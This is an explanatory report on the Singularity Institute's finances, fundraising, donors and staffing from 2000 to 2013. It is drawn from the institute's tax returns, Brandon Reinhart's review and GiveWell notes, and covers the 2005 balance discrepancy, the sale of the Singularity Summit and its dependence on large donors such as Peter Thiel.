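# Finances, fundraising and staffing of the Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2013

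## The Singularity Institute and the public records of its money

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity concerned with creating machines more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins incorporated it in Georgia on 27 July 2000. It never spent much more than $1.3 million in a year under that name, and in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Most public information about its early finances comes from its annual US tax returns, its bulletins and appeals, and two outside reviews in 2011.

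On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the institute had become a tax-exempt public charity and would now take donations, which American donors could deduct from their taxable income. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that Issa Rice began. In December 2012 it sold the Singularity Summit, its yearly public conference, to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to stop using a name so close to the buyer's. MIRI (2013) announced the resulting change of name, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013, and added that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or partisan-sounding name.

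The founders at first meant to build an AI themselves. In an April 2001 notice, Yudkowsky (2001) gave the institute's long-term purpose as designing and teaching a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which would become the first AI to surpass humans. The institute's returns for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was its term for an AI that reliably keeps goals good for humanity. From 2007 the stated purpose also included supporting research and a research community, and from 2010 it listed developing the theory of safe AI first. By 2013 it covered research, public awareness and advice, and listed building an AI last, only "as necessary". In the same year, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research. Donors in 2001 and 2012 were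 therefore paying for rather different things, although building an AI remained part of the stated purpose.

The institute had no executive director for more than three years, and Yudkowsky was still writing to supporters about the need for one in April 2003. Tyler Emerson took the post in March 2004 and left in early 2009. Michael Vassar, who had helped arrange matching funds for a 2007 appeal, introduced himself as president in February 2009 in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009). Edge's *Michael Vassar* dates the end of his presidency to January 2012. Luke Muehlhauser, who was still an intern in April 2011, became executive director that November, about two months before Vassar's presidency ended, and stayed until 2015.

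### Reading a Form 990

Most US charities above a modest size must send the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a yearly return on Form 990, or on a shorter version called Form 990-EZ. Anyone may inspect the completed form. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 and Form 990-EZ* (2000), a charity generally also had to attach a list of everyone who gave $5,000 or more in the year, but the IRS did not make that list public for ordinary charities. The public part of a return therefore gives a good idea of how much a charity received but little information about who gave it.

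A few lines in these records contain most of the information. Contributions are gifts and grants. Program service revenue is money a charity earns from its own activities, which for the institute came almost entirely from Summit tickets and sponsorships. Total revenue also includes investment income and one-off items such as asset sales. The one-off items can make the total misleading, because they can't be expected to recur every year. In 2012 they made up a fifth of the institute's revenue.

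Net assets are what the charity owns minus what it owes on the last day of the year. They also help check the other figures, since the opening balance plus the year's surplus should equal the closing balance. The 2011 figures in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of charity returns, add up exactly. The institute began that year with $439,831, ran a deficit of $9,388 and ended with $430,443.

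Spending is harder to interpret because the form sorts costs by type, and a single activity can involve several types. The institute put the cost of the 2007 Summit at $101,577, but that amount is spread across more than one part of the return. Subtracting the "program" expense line from program service revenue therefore does not give the Summit's profit.

Charities report officer compensation, the pay of directors and top staff, on one line and the wages of other employees on another. Independent contractors are not employees, so payments to them go under fees or other expenses, even if they work at the charity every day. For 2010 the institute reported $201,200 in officer compensation and nothing in other salaries. Yet in February 2011 its staff described three people, outside the full-time payroll, who received room, board and $1,500 a month. If the institute was already paying such stipends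 in 2010, which seems likely for a fellowship program begun in 2009, it must have reported them somewhere other than the wage line. The zero therefore doesn't show that only officers did paid work. The IRS added a line for contractors to the short form for 2008, but it covers only the highest-paid ones.

Until 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. From 2006 it reported the pay of all its key officers as salary, so part of that year's jump in officer compensation came from the change in reporting.

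### Which returns exist

The institute switched between the long and short forms, and the amount of detail available for a year depends on which one it used.

| Year | Return filed |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Form 990-EZ |
| 2001 | A return exists; MIRI's public list does not give the form type |
| 2002–2004 | Form 990-EZ |
| 2005–2007 | Form 990 |
| 2008 | Form 990-EZ |
| 2009–2013 | Form 990 |

The Institute's size mostly explains which form it filed. In the early years, a charity could use the short form if its gross receipts (everything it took in, before subtracting costs) were under $100,000 and its assets were under $250,000. A charity below those limits could still choose the long form, so the Institute's switch to it in 2005 does not by itself prove that receipts had passed $100,000.

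The institute could return to the short form in 2008 because the IRS, while phasing in a redesigned Form 990, had raised the short form's limits for that year to $1 million in receipts and $2.5 million in assets, according to the IRS's *Form 990 Series*. For 2009 the IRS lowered the limits to $500,000 and $1.25 million, and the institute's gross receipts of $631,794 put it back on the long form. As a result, the public records are among the least detailed for 2008, the only year between 2002 and 2009 for which the institute reported a deficit.

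MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a return for every year from 2000, and ProPublica has documents from 2001 onward. Brandon Reinhart's summary of the filings begins in 2002, and he left the rows for 2000 and 2001 empty in his spreadsheet because he had no figures for them. On the 2000 form, the institute explained that it had no financial history before that July. It may not have needed to file that year, because the IRS excused a charity in its first year if gifts and pledges came to $37,500 or less, and the founders may not have raised more than that within five months.

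ProPublica has only the scanned forms for 2001 to 2009. From 2010 it also has figures that the IRS extracted line by line, but ProPublica warns that these may not reflect amended returns.

### How far to trust each source

The returns deserve the most weight because they follow fixed definitions, cover whole calendar years and went to an authority that can penalise a bad filing. They are still the institute's own account of its finances, and MIRI publishes no outside accountant's report for the years before 2012. The 2012 report is a review, in which an accountant asks questions and looks for figures that seem out of line. The first full audit that MIRI publishes, in which the accountant tests the underlying records, is for 2016.

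The institute's own bulletins and web pages provide details that the returns leave out, such as when an appeal opened, who joined, and which donors were willing to be named. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, listed recent donors in the same issue as a challenge grant and a campaign for a new website. The list is useful, but its writer was asking for money. Someone has also edited the older posts, at least to update the institute's name. Vassar's 2009 introduction now describes him as becoming "President of MIRI", a name that was not chosen until 2013. Until 2011, the institute also had little in the way of a plan against which donors could compare its spending. Muehlhauser, in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, recalled putting more than a hundred hours into its first strategic plan, which dates from that year.

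*SIAI—An Examination* (Brandon Reinhart, 2011) is the fullest outside summary of the early filings. Reinhart posted it on LessWrong, a discussion forum that the institute had helped to found. He had no affiliation with the institute and had not given to it before he began, though he had pledged to pay for someone's place at one of its training camps. He downloaded the returns for 2002 to 2009, copied them into a spreadsheet and looked for balances that didn't add up. By the end he had decided to donate more than he had pledged, and he told readers that he could not keep his support for the institute out of his writing.

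His figures are more useful than the conclusions he draws from them. For instance, he treats growing assets as a sign that the institute used its funds well, but they show only that it took in more than it spent. He also used other sources for information missing from the tax returns. His list of large gifts for 2010 comes from the institute's donor page, and his source for one 2006 gift is a conversation with the institute. But he published his working, invited corrections and printed at least one, from Yudkowsky, who explained that his 2009 pay looked too high because the payroll company had issued his first month's salary for 2010 in the wrong tax year.

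The other outside assessment came from GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. GiveWell (2010) said in a blog post that AI carried enormous risks and upsides but that the institute did not seem a strong opportunity for donors. The following February, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the fellowship program, and others at the institute. Karnofsky (2011) published the notes after Murray and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had added comments and corrections. Staff put total expenses at around $500,000 a year and the past year's income at $500,000 to $700,000. Willey later supplied the exact receipts for 2009. Karnofsky did not change the other figures because both sides had agreed to publish them as rough estimates.

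The figures staff gave Karnofsky were rough. On its return for 2010, the institute reported $644,669 in expenses and $914,898 in revenue. Much of the difference between the staff's figures and the return probably comes from the Summit. Just before giving their total, staff mentioned that the Summit slightly more than paid for itself, which suggests that they had left out both its costs and its revenue. Subtracting the $158,891 of program service revenue, as a stand-in for the Summit's cost, from the 2010 expenses leaves about $486,000, close to what they told Karnofsky. Contributions that year were $756,002, so their estimate of income was still somewhat low. The notes are most useful for arrangements that a tax return would not show, such as who lived in the shared house and on what terms, and they should not override a filed total.

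### Two errors in the filings

Reinhart found two places where the institute's balances did not follow from one another, in addition to a 2009 shortfall explained by a theft of $118,803.

The 2004 error is tiny. Line 18 of the short form reads $32,445.76, but the entries above it give $32,450.41, and the wrong figure carries through to the year-end balance. Reinhart calls this a discrepancy of $4.86, but his own two figures differ by $4.65. The institute opened 2005 with the correct amount, and the mistake does not affect later years. The balance sheet in Part II agrees with the faulty sum in Part I, which suggests that whoever prepared the return copied the total across. Agreement between two parts of one of these early returns is therefore weak evidence that either part is right.

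Going by the 2005 return, the institute should have started 2006 with $165,284, but it reported $95,105. The $70,179 difference is 42 percent of the expected balance.

Reinhart attributes the gap between the 2005 closing balance and the 2006 opening balance to the institute leaving most of its program costs out of the expense section of its 2005 return. Elsewhere on that return, it reported program costs of about $72,000, which is within $2,000 of the gap. If he is right, the 2006 opening balance is correct, and the 2005 return understates spending by about $70,000 and overstates the surplus and closing balance by the same amount.

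Reinhart also says that the money is not missing, because the balances in later returns come out as expected. But later balances build on the $95,105, so they would come out as expected whether the institute had spent the $70,179 on programs, lost it or never had it. The near match with the $72,000 does provide decent evidence, but he cites neither an amended return nor an explanation from the institute to confirm it.

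In practice, the problem is confined to one year. A series of balances can use $95,105 for the end of 2005 and continue from there. The 2005 spending and surplus figures need either a correction of about $70,000 or a warning, as does any growth rate that starts or ends in that year. Someone who accepted the 2005 return without correction would conclude that the institute entered 2006, the year of its first Summit, with far more in reserve than it had.

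The same check can also be applied to the years after Reinhart's summary ends. The 2011 balances agree to the dollar. The 2012 closing balance is $2,000 higher than the opening balance plus the surplus, and the 2013 closing balance is $5,609 higher. These differences need not be errors, since the long form allows for changes in net assets that are not counted as revenue or expenses, such as a rise in the value of investments the charity still holds. Each difference is less than half a percent of that year's closing balance.

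## Income, spending and reserves, year by year

Between 2010 and 2013 the Singularity Institute took in about $5.2 million and spent about $3.6 million. These are the only years with complete figures, because ProPublica's line-by-line data starts in 2010. For earlier years, the table below relies on Reinhart's reading of the returns, the 2009 receipts that Amy Willey sent to Karnofsky, and calculations from other figures. A dash means that these sources give no figure, and a dagger marks a calculated number.

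| Year | Revenue ($) | Contributions ($) | Program service revenue ($) | Spending ($) | Surplus or deficit ($) | Net assets at year end ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | under 100,000† | — | — | — | — | — |
| 2001 | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| 2002 | under 100,000† | — | 0 | under 100,000† | surplus | — |
| 2003 | under 100,000† | — | 0 | under 100,000† | surplus | — |
| 2004 | under 100,000† | — | 0 | under 100,000† | surplus | 32,450 |
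| 2005 | — | — | 0 | — | 62,655† | 95,105 |
| 2006 | — | — | 0 | — | surplus | — |
| 2007 | — | at least 323,000† | first year | — | surplus | — |
| 2008 | under 1,000,000† | — | — | — | deficit | — |
| 2009 | 631,794 (gross receipts) | — | — | 513,000 to 632,000† | surplus, before a theft | 169,602† |
| 2010 | 914,898 | 756,002 | 158,891 | 644,669 | 270,229 | 439,831 |
| 2011 | 946,356 | 664,211 | 282,134 | 955,744 | −9,388 | 430,443 |
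| 2012 | 1,633,946 | 1,006,055 | 295,086 | 1,314,099 | 319,847 | 752,290 |
| 2013 | 1,722,383 | 1,329,419 | 1,203 | 702,093 | 1,020,290 | 1,778,189 |

The upper limits in the table are the most an organization could receive in a year and still file the short form. For 2005, the table uses the corrected closing balance; the uncorrected return would give a surplus of about $132,800. The 2009 balance is calculated from the 2010 figures. The institute ended 2010 with $439,831 after a surplus of $270,229, so it should have started that year with $169,602.

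### Small budgets to 2005

The institute took in less than $100,000 in each of 2002, 2003 and 2004. It also spent less than that each year, since Reinhart found a surplus in all three. The surpluses can't have been large, because at the end of 2004, more than four years after its founders incorporated it, the institute had $32,450, which might have paid one modest salary for a year.

The balance roughly tripled in 2005, to $95,105. Part of the increase may have come in the last days of the year, because a matching appeal opened on 20 December.

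### Growth from 2006 and the 2008 deficit

Reinhart dates the institute's real growth to 2006 and attributes it to a few large donors. By 2007 three people were giving a total of $323,000, more than three times the most the institute could have received from all donors in any year from 2002 to 2004.

In 2008 the institute spent more than it took in. Reinhart thought it was using up a surplus from 2007, which is plausible, but the filings he worked from would look much the same if the institute had budgeted for gifts that never came. The deficit probably came from higher spending, since Reinhart describes contributions as growing steadily after 2006 and thought the institute spent more in 2008 than in 2009. Timelines lists several new activities for 2008, including a summer intern program and a grant to help start OpenCog, an open-source AI project led by the institute's research director.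 It gives no costs for either, so how much they added to the deficit is unknown.

In an earlier draft of his review, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), Reinhart noted that the institute's assets would have grown in 2009 but for a theft of $118,803. The year's surplus before the theft was therefore between zero and $118,803. Willey put gross receipts at $631,794. If revenue was close to that, which seems reasonable for a charity with little to sell, spending was between about $513,000 and $632,000.

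If Reinhart was right that 2008 was the more expensive year, the institute spent more than $513,000 that year too. It had spent less than $100,000 in 2004, so its budget grew at least fivefold in four years. Its savings did not grow as fast. The $169,602 left at the end of 2009 would have covered only three or four months of spending at that year's rate.

### Spending doubles, 2010 to 2012

The institute rebuilt its savings in 2010. It kept $270,229 of the $914,898 it took in, and its balance rose to more than two and a half times its opening level. In February 2011, staff told Karnofsky that they liked to have "a slight surplus" available for conferences or for people they might want to hire. But the 2010 surplus was equal to 42 percent of the year's spending. It may have been larger than they intended, or larger than they knew, since their estimates of the year's income were somewhat low.

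Revenue rose again in 2011, by about 3 percent. Contributions fell by $91,791, or 12 percent, but program service revenue rose by $123,243. Summit revenue was worth much less to the institute than the same amount in donations, because the institute had to spend most or all of it on running the Summit. Total spending grew by 48 percent, and the large surplus of 2010 turned into a deficit of $9,388.

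The 2012 figures look much healthier. Contributions passed $1 million for the first time in the four years with full data, and the institute reported a surplus of $319,847. But its revenue included $332,324 from selling assets. Without that line, revenue was:

$1,633,946 − $332,324 = $1,301,622

and the result for the year was:

$1,301,622 − $1,314,099 = −$12,477

That is a deficit of about 1 percent of spending. In 2012, as in 2011, the institute spent almost exactly what it received from donors and conference-goers. Without the asset sale, it would have ended 2012 with about $420,000, slightly less than it had two years earlier.

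Spending more than doubled between 2010 and 2012, from $644,669 to $1,314,099. Pay for officers and other employees rose from $201,200 to $428,321, which accounts for about a third of the increase. All other spending, including contractors, travel, venues and stipends, doubled from $443,469 to $885,778.

The Summit can explain only part of the growth in non-pay spending. Program service revenue rose by $136,195 over the two years, and if the Summit's costs rose by the same amount, they accounted for less than a third of that growth. Much of the rest probably went on teaching people to reason better. In February 2011 staff were planning a "Rationality Bootcamp" that would run from early June to mid-August. MIRI (2012) reported in its July 2012 newsletter that it had built up the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, enough that CFAR should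 be able to separate later that year. CFAR held five workshops in 2012. The institute also redesigned its main website. Without cost figures for these projects, it is hard to say how the money was divided between them.

According to the same newsletter, the institute had obtained $40,000 a month of free advertising from Google. This probably does not appear in the table, because charities generally leave donated services out of contributions on Form 990. The full allowance would come to $480,000 a year, nearly half of what donors gave in 2012, but the institute may well not have used all of it. Adding the $480,000 to the institute's income would therefore be a mistake, though the advertising gave it more publicity than its cash budget would suggest.

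### The Singularity Summit as a business

The first Summit was a free event at Stanford on 13 May 2006. The institute then held one every year until October 2012, mostly in the Bay Area but twice in New York. Reinhart wrote that admission stayed free until 2008, but this is probably a mistake. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, sent on 12 August 2007, Emerson (2007) invited readers of a mailing list to buy tickets for $50, adding that such an event would normally cost hundreds. Reinhart himself dates the institute's first program service revenue to 2007 and says that all such revenue came from the Summit.

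Full-price tickets to the 2007 Summit were $50, so the event was unlikely to pay for itself. The institute reported a cost of $101,577, which would have taken 2,032 full-price tickets to cover. The Summit was then an outreach program that recovered some of its costs. Emerson said openly that the price was low to attract a large audience and raise awareness.

Later Summits were much more commercial, and by 2011 a ticket cost several hundred dollars. Program service revenue was $158,891 in 2010. It rose 78 percent in 2011, to $282,134, and another 5 percent in 2012, to $295,086. The 2011 and 2012 totals are best treated as upper limits on Summit revenue, because any fees the institute charged for its camps and workshops would normally go on the same line. Reinhart's statement that the Summit was the only source of program revenue is based on returns only through 2009.

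It is less clear whether the Summit made a profit. In his April 2011 draft Reinhart described it as roughly breaking even, but in the finished version he wrote that it had produced a surplus in 2010 and could grow into a reliable source of income. Staff told Karnofsky that it was "(slightly) revenue-positive". These three statements may all come from the institute itself, because Reinhart had been talking to people there and did not yet have the 2010 return when he wrote.

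Nobody specified whether the surplus was calculated after deducting pay for staff time. Willey was executive producer of the Summits from 2010 to 2012 and also chief operating officer, earning about $50,000 a year. If she spent a quarter of her time on the 2010 Summit, her pay for that work was $12,500, or 8 percent of the year's program revenue; if she spent half, it was 16 percent. Vassar, the institute's former president, also worked on the Summits, and the institute thanked them both by name when it sold the Summit. He had been earning about $60,000. Staff called the surplus slight, so deducting part of both salaries could easily eliminate it.

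The institute may already have subtracted some of this, since it sometimes charged staff pay to a program. Its 2009 return listed $83,934 as the cost of Yudkowsky's writing, and in the comments on Reinhart's draft Yudkowsky said that this sounded right for his whole salary that year. But staff were giving Karnofsky rough numbers in conversation, and "revenue-positive" most naturally means that ticket sales and sponsorship exceeded the bills. The reading most favourable to the institute is that the Summit broke even after staff time, but a small loss seems more likely.

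The Summit also had benefits that did not appear on its own line in the accounts. Reinhart argued that people who met there might later donate, and that press coverage made the institute's concerns more respectable. One large gift from a donor who came through the Summit would have been many times a quarter of Willey's salary. The returns record such a gift as an ordinary contribution, so it cannot be credited to the Summit.

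### The sale to Singularity University

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. Neither side published the price. The institute was to remain a co-producer of the Summit in some later years. Singularity University planned a larger event built around its own courses, which ranged from robotics to energy. Its chancellor, Ray Kurzweil, had helped to found the Summit in 2006.

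The institute told supporters that most of the proceeds from the sale were going into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers, not to its ordinary work. MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012), an appeal dated the same day as the sale, included a note saying this, and MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) repeated it two weeks later. The institute had reason to stress the point, since donors might otherwise have concluded that it no longer needed their money that winter.

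The $332,324 of asset sales in 2012 was probably the price of the Summit, but this is an inference, because ProPublica's extract gives only a total for the line and does not identify the asset. The line was negative in 2014, so it must show gains after subtracting what the assets had cost. The institute had built up the conference and the name itself, so they would have had little recorded cost, and nearly the whole payment would count as a gain.

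Investments are an unlikely alternative explanation for 2012, because the institute would have had to make $332,324 on shares. It started the year with total assets of $439,304, and its investment income for 2011 was $11, which suggests that it kept its money in something close to a checking account.

The $365,806 in 2013 is harder to identify. It could be a second payment from Singularity University. In the announcement, Muehlhauser referred to "the funding we receive from SU", without suggesting that it had all arrived, and the singularity.org domain, part of what the university had bought, changed hands only in 2013. According to Timelines, the domain still redirected to MIRI's new site on 4 July, and Singularity University was operating it by 4 August. Two payments would also fit MIRI's bookkeeping, because the older cash method records each instalment in the year it arrives. MIRI's *2014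 review* (2015) mentions that it had only recently finished switching to accrual accounting, which records income when a charity earns it.

But by 2013 MIRI also had more than trivial investments. Its investment income rose from $481 to $22,876, and in 2014 it reported a loss of $129,329 on asset sales. That loss can't have come from the Summit, so MIRI was evidently selling something else that could fall in value. Timelines records a gift of cryptocurrency worth $500,000 in about January 2014, which might explain the loss, and similar holdings could have produced a gain the year before. The 2013 line may therefore be a Summit payment, an investment gain or some of each, so it would be unsafe to add the two years together to get a sale price of $698,130.

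Even the lower figure, $332,324, would have been a good price for the Summit, which made almost no profit and took in slightly less than that in a full year. Singularity University was presumably paying to gain an audience and to end the confusion between two organisations with nearly the same name. It did not keep the Summit going in its original form.

### The fall in spending in 2013

Spending fell by $612,006 in 2013, or 47 percent. Most of the reduction came from costs other than pay.

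| Cost | 2012 ($) | 2013 ($) | Change ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer compensation | 239,592 | 221,132 | −18,460 |
| Other salaries and wages | 188,729 | 80,257 | −108,472 |
| All other costs | 885,778 | 400,704 | −485,074 |
| Total | 1,314,099 | 702,093 | −612,006 |

Two large activities left the budget at almost the same time. Singularity University took over the Summit, and CFAR became a separate organisation by December 2012. If the 2012 Summit cost about as much as the $295,086 of program revenue, losing it explains nearly half of the $612,006 fall in spending, and CFAR and everything else explain the remaining $317,000 or so. Spending on old activities probably fell by more than $612,006, because MIRI also paid for new things in 2013, including five research workshops.

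Some people who had worked on outreach and operations also left. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) included a farewell to Willey, who had moved to Michigan in late 2012. Michael Anissimov, who had handled media, left in January 2013, and an executive assistant left in April because, MIRI said, its needs had changed. Officer compensation changed little.

MIRI nearly halved its spending in 2013, but it was not short of money. Contributions rose by 32 percent, to $1,329,419. Even without Summit ticket sales, its income excluding asset sales was $1,356,577, about $42,000 more than it had spent in 2012. Its surplus for the year was $1,020,290, or $654,484 excluding asset sales.

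MIRI's spending rose from its 2013 low to $947,787 in 2014 and $1,652,563 in 2015, well above the 2012 level. Spending seems to have been low in 2013 because MIRI had already shed the costs of the Summit and CFAR but had not yet built a research staff large enough to cost as much.

### Months of reserves

A charity's reserves are easier to judge as a length of time than as a sum of money. Dividing net assets by the year's spending and multiplying by twelve gives the number of months it could keep going at the same rate if all income stopped. For 2012 the calculation is:

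$752,290 ÷ $1,314,099 = 0.572

0.572 × 12 = 6.9 months

This measure uses past spending, which is a problem because the institute's spending changed so quickly. The table below therefore also shows each balance divided by the following year's spending, which is closer to what the money had to cover.

| End of year | Months at that year's spending | Months at the next year's spending |
|---|---|---|
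| 2009 | 3 to 4 | 3.2 |
| 2010 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| 2011 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 6.9 | 12.9 |
| 2013 | 30.4 | 22.5 |

Reinhart suggested in 2011 that the institute aim for a year's reserves. At the end of that year it had 5.4 months' worth by the usual measure, based on 2011 spending. But it was about to raise spending by more than a third, so the money would have lasted less than four months into 2012. A failed winter appeal could have forced the institute to cut staff by the spring.

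The 2012 figure needs a different correction because of the separate fund for researchers. If the $332,324 was the payment for the Summit, and "most" of it means between just over half and nearly all, then between $166,000 and $332,000 of the year-end balance was not meant for ordinary costs. The rest would have covered only 3.8 to 5.4 months of spending at the 2012 rate. As far as its announcements show, the institute set the money aside by its own decision, so it could presumably have used the fund in an emergency.

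Reserves jumped to 30 months of spending in 2013 because MIRI held more money and spent less, and the two changes had effects of similar size. At the 2012 rate of spending, the $1,778,189 that MIRI held at the end of 2013 would have lasted 16 months, up from 6.9 a year earlier. The fall in spending added the other 14. Almost none of the balance was owed to creditors, as liabilities were only $8,594. But the 30-month figure was based on the spending of a much smaller organisation than the one that had existed in 2012. At MIRI's 2015 rate of spending, the same balance would have lasted about 13 months.

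## Who gave the money

Reinhart concluded in 2011 that Peter Thiel and several other large donors supplied most of the institute's revenue. Thiel, a venture capitalist and co-founder of PayPal, began giving in the winter of 2005–06. Before that, the institute operated on much smaller sums, probably with help from its founders. Later, people who read Yudkowsky's essays and fiction online also began to donate.

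### The founders' circle

The institute did not take donations from the public until April 2001, so the founders or people close to them presumably paid for its first months. Yudkowsky was probably not the main source, since he soon depended on the institute for his income. Brian and Sabine Atkins are therefore the most likely early backers, but the available records don't list any amounts from them.

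For years afterwards, the couple had a say in how the institute spent its money. In January 2008 both were still on its board, with Tyler Emerson, Ray Kurzweil and Michael Raimondi.

When the institute opened to the public, Yudkowsky invited gifts by check, credit card or PayPal. These gifts can't have added up to much. Total receipts stayed under $100,000 a year from 2002 to 2004, so one well-off household could have covered most of the budget.

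### Thiel and the donors of 2007

Thiel's first known support was a promise to match $100,000 of other people's gifts, and the appeal reached its target. Timelines records that he joined the institute's board of advisors on 13 February 2006, six days before the appeal closed. His match was more than the institute had received in total in any year from 2002 to 2004.

In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Reinhart found details of large gifts from several earlier years in the institute's 2009 return.

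Gifts like these did not always continue. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a donor list last updated on 30 April 2026, lists Cartmell's all-time total as $146,700. If that total includes the 2007 gift, he gave at most $71,700 in all other years combined. Zahra is not on the list, but it includes only people who wished to be named, so he may have given again.

In February 2011 staff told Karnofsky that Thiel had given $250,000 over the past year, twice his 2007 gift. They also mentioned a new donor, Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype. They said Tallinn had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had not found one. That winter Tallinn and Edwin Evans, a technology entrepreneur, had offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts.

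Karnofsky had said that few impressive people explicitly endorsed the institute, so staff brought up two of its donors, Thiel and Tallinn. Karnofsky replied that a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind.

### Readers who became donors

Yudkowsky's essays and fiction brought in donors, although the effect took some years to become clear. He wrote essays on reasoning for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006, and then for LessWrong from 2009. In February 2010 he began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free online novel in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would.

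The best evidence comes from a survey in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it. Of the roughly 35 people who answered, 21 had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on the two sites and four through the Harry Potter story, so about 70 percent had found it through his writing.

That is a share of people, and the share of money could be very different. Someone who gave $3,001 counts the same in the survey as someone who gave $100,000. Thiel had started giving before either site existed. Still, the 25 donors who came through Yudkowsky's writing must have given a total of at least $75,000 in 2013. The institute had put the cost of his writing in 2009 at $83,934, so their gifts in 2013 covered at least most of the cost of a year of that work, and probably far exceeded it.

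In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous donor said LessWrong had first persuaded them that Friendly AI mattered more than the causes they had cared about before. They then looked through MIRI's blog and papers, which they described largely as a sanity check on a decision they had already made. MIRI chose which story to publish, so it may not be typical, but it suggests that at least some donors had settled on the cause before they compared the institute with other places to give.

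MIRI now credits Reinhart with donating $50,050, well above his original pledge, though he may have given some of that after 2013. Before he read the tax returns, he had expected the institute to be funded by small gifts from enthusiasts.

The Visiting Fellows program also brought in donors. Staff told Karnofsky that it cost about $15,000 a month and had "almost paid for itself" in donations, but they did not say how they had worked this out. At that rate a full year would cost $180,000, nearly a quarter of what donors gave in 2010. It would be surprising if fellows and their friends had given that much, and staff may have been counting donations from people who would have given anyway.

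It was harder to raise a significant amount from small gifts. In a comment on Reinhart's review, Louie Helm, who coordinated the institute's fundraising, asked readers to give through its page on Causes, a Facebook fundraising service. The page had raised $9,606.01 in total, equal to about 1.3 percent of the institute's contributions for 2010 alone. Helm said the institute ranked only about 350th among charities on the service. Causes kept 4.75 percent in fees, but he thought the publicity was worth it.

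Some donors gave several thousand dollars at a time, often more than once, which put them between the small donors and Thiel. In the comments on *MIRI’s Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (2013), one of them reported mailing a check for $10,000 and said they were happier with the organisation than ever. MIRI separately counted people whose giving reached $5,000 for the first time, and included money from their employers' matching schemes in that total.

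### Why the records name only some donors

The IRS keeps the names of an ordinary charity's larger contributors private, but its instructions for 2007 returns say that "parts of" the schedule listing them may be open to the public. A reader may therefore be able to see that someone gave $50,000, but not who it was.

The names for 2007 probably became public because of a different rule. A charity like the institute generally has to show that at least a third of its support comes from the public, and gifts from any one private donor count towards that third only up to 2 percent of total support. The charity must therefore calculate how much its biggest donors gave above that limit, and the institute seems to have included some of these calculations in its 2009 return. Under the same rule, a charity that depends on a few rich people can eventually put its tax status at risk.

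The institute's own records were hard to use as well. Michael Anissimov compiled a donor list by going through thousands of PayPal records that mixed gifts with payments for Summit tickets. The list was his best effort, and he asked anyone he had missed to get in touch.

The totals in MIRI's current *Top Contributors* list include donations made after 2013, so they don't show how much each donor gave in the period covered here. The list gives $1,631,447 for Tallinn and $639,196 for Evans, up from $1,085,447 and $564,197 in the November 2021 version. A third of Tallinn's current total was therefore added after that version. The totals for recent donors also include "matching funds leveraged", so MIRI may credit someone with money that another person paid.

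The Thiel Foundation's total of $1,627,000 is more informative, because practically all of it must have arrived by the end of 2014. The total did not change between the two versions, and in 2021 MIRI listed the foundation among donors who had given less than $500 since the start of 2015. Because the total may include gifts from 2014, and MIRI does not say whether it includes Thiel's personal gifts, it is best treated as an upper limit on what the foundation gave by the end of 2013.

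### The largest donors' share

The sources support estimates for only two periods, plus an upper limit for 2010 to 2014. They include too few individual amounts to calculate shares for 2011, 2012 or 2013 separately.

| Period | From Thiel ($) | Total received ($) | Thiel's share | Share of three largest known donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 125,000 | 323,000 to 646,000 | 19–39% | 50–100% |
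| Year to February 2011 | 250,000 | 500,000 to 700,000 | 36–50% | 54–75% |
| 2010–2014 | at most 1,627,000 | 4,993,243 | at most 33% | — |

Total public support for 2007 is uncertain because Reinhart did not state it in his text. He wrote that the three named gifts, worth $323,000, made up most of it. If "most" means at least half, the total was no more than $646,000.

Thiel's share for the year to February 2011 is given as a range because staff only roughly estimated income. The lower end is more likely, because they seem to have underestimated what the institute received. His $250,000 would be 33 percent of the $756,002 in contributions that ProPublica shows for 2010. The figure for three donors assumes that Tallinn and Evans paid the full $125,000 they had offered, and that staff counted it in the same twelve months. The three would have supplied about half of the $756,002.

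The last row uses the Thiel Foundation's lifetime total. Even if all of it had arrived in 2010 or later, it would have been a third of what the institute received from donors in those five years. The true share was probably lower, since some of the money likely came earlier. But Thiel's share may have been higher in some years, and any personal gifts missing from the total would raise his overall share.

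The institute relied heavily on Thiel, but he probably did not pay for most of its work in any year for which there are figures. Losing him and one or two other donors at the same time would have been far more serious than losing him alone.

### Depending on a few people

Reinhart warned that a significant loss of donations would force the institute to cut its services. He thought such a loss might be unlikely, but he wanted a broader base of supporters. The institute had so few large donors that losing one could have been enough to force those cuts.

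Reinhart's warning was more accurate for 2011, when he wrote it, than for 2010. In 2010 the institute had a surplus of $270,229, so it could have lost $250,000 and still finished about $20,000 ahead. The same loss in 2011 would have turned a small deficit into one of about $259,000 and left the institute with roughly $180,000, enough for a little over two months at that year's rate of spending.
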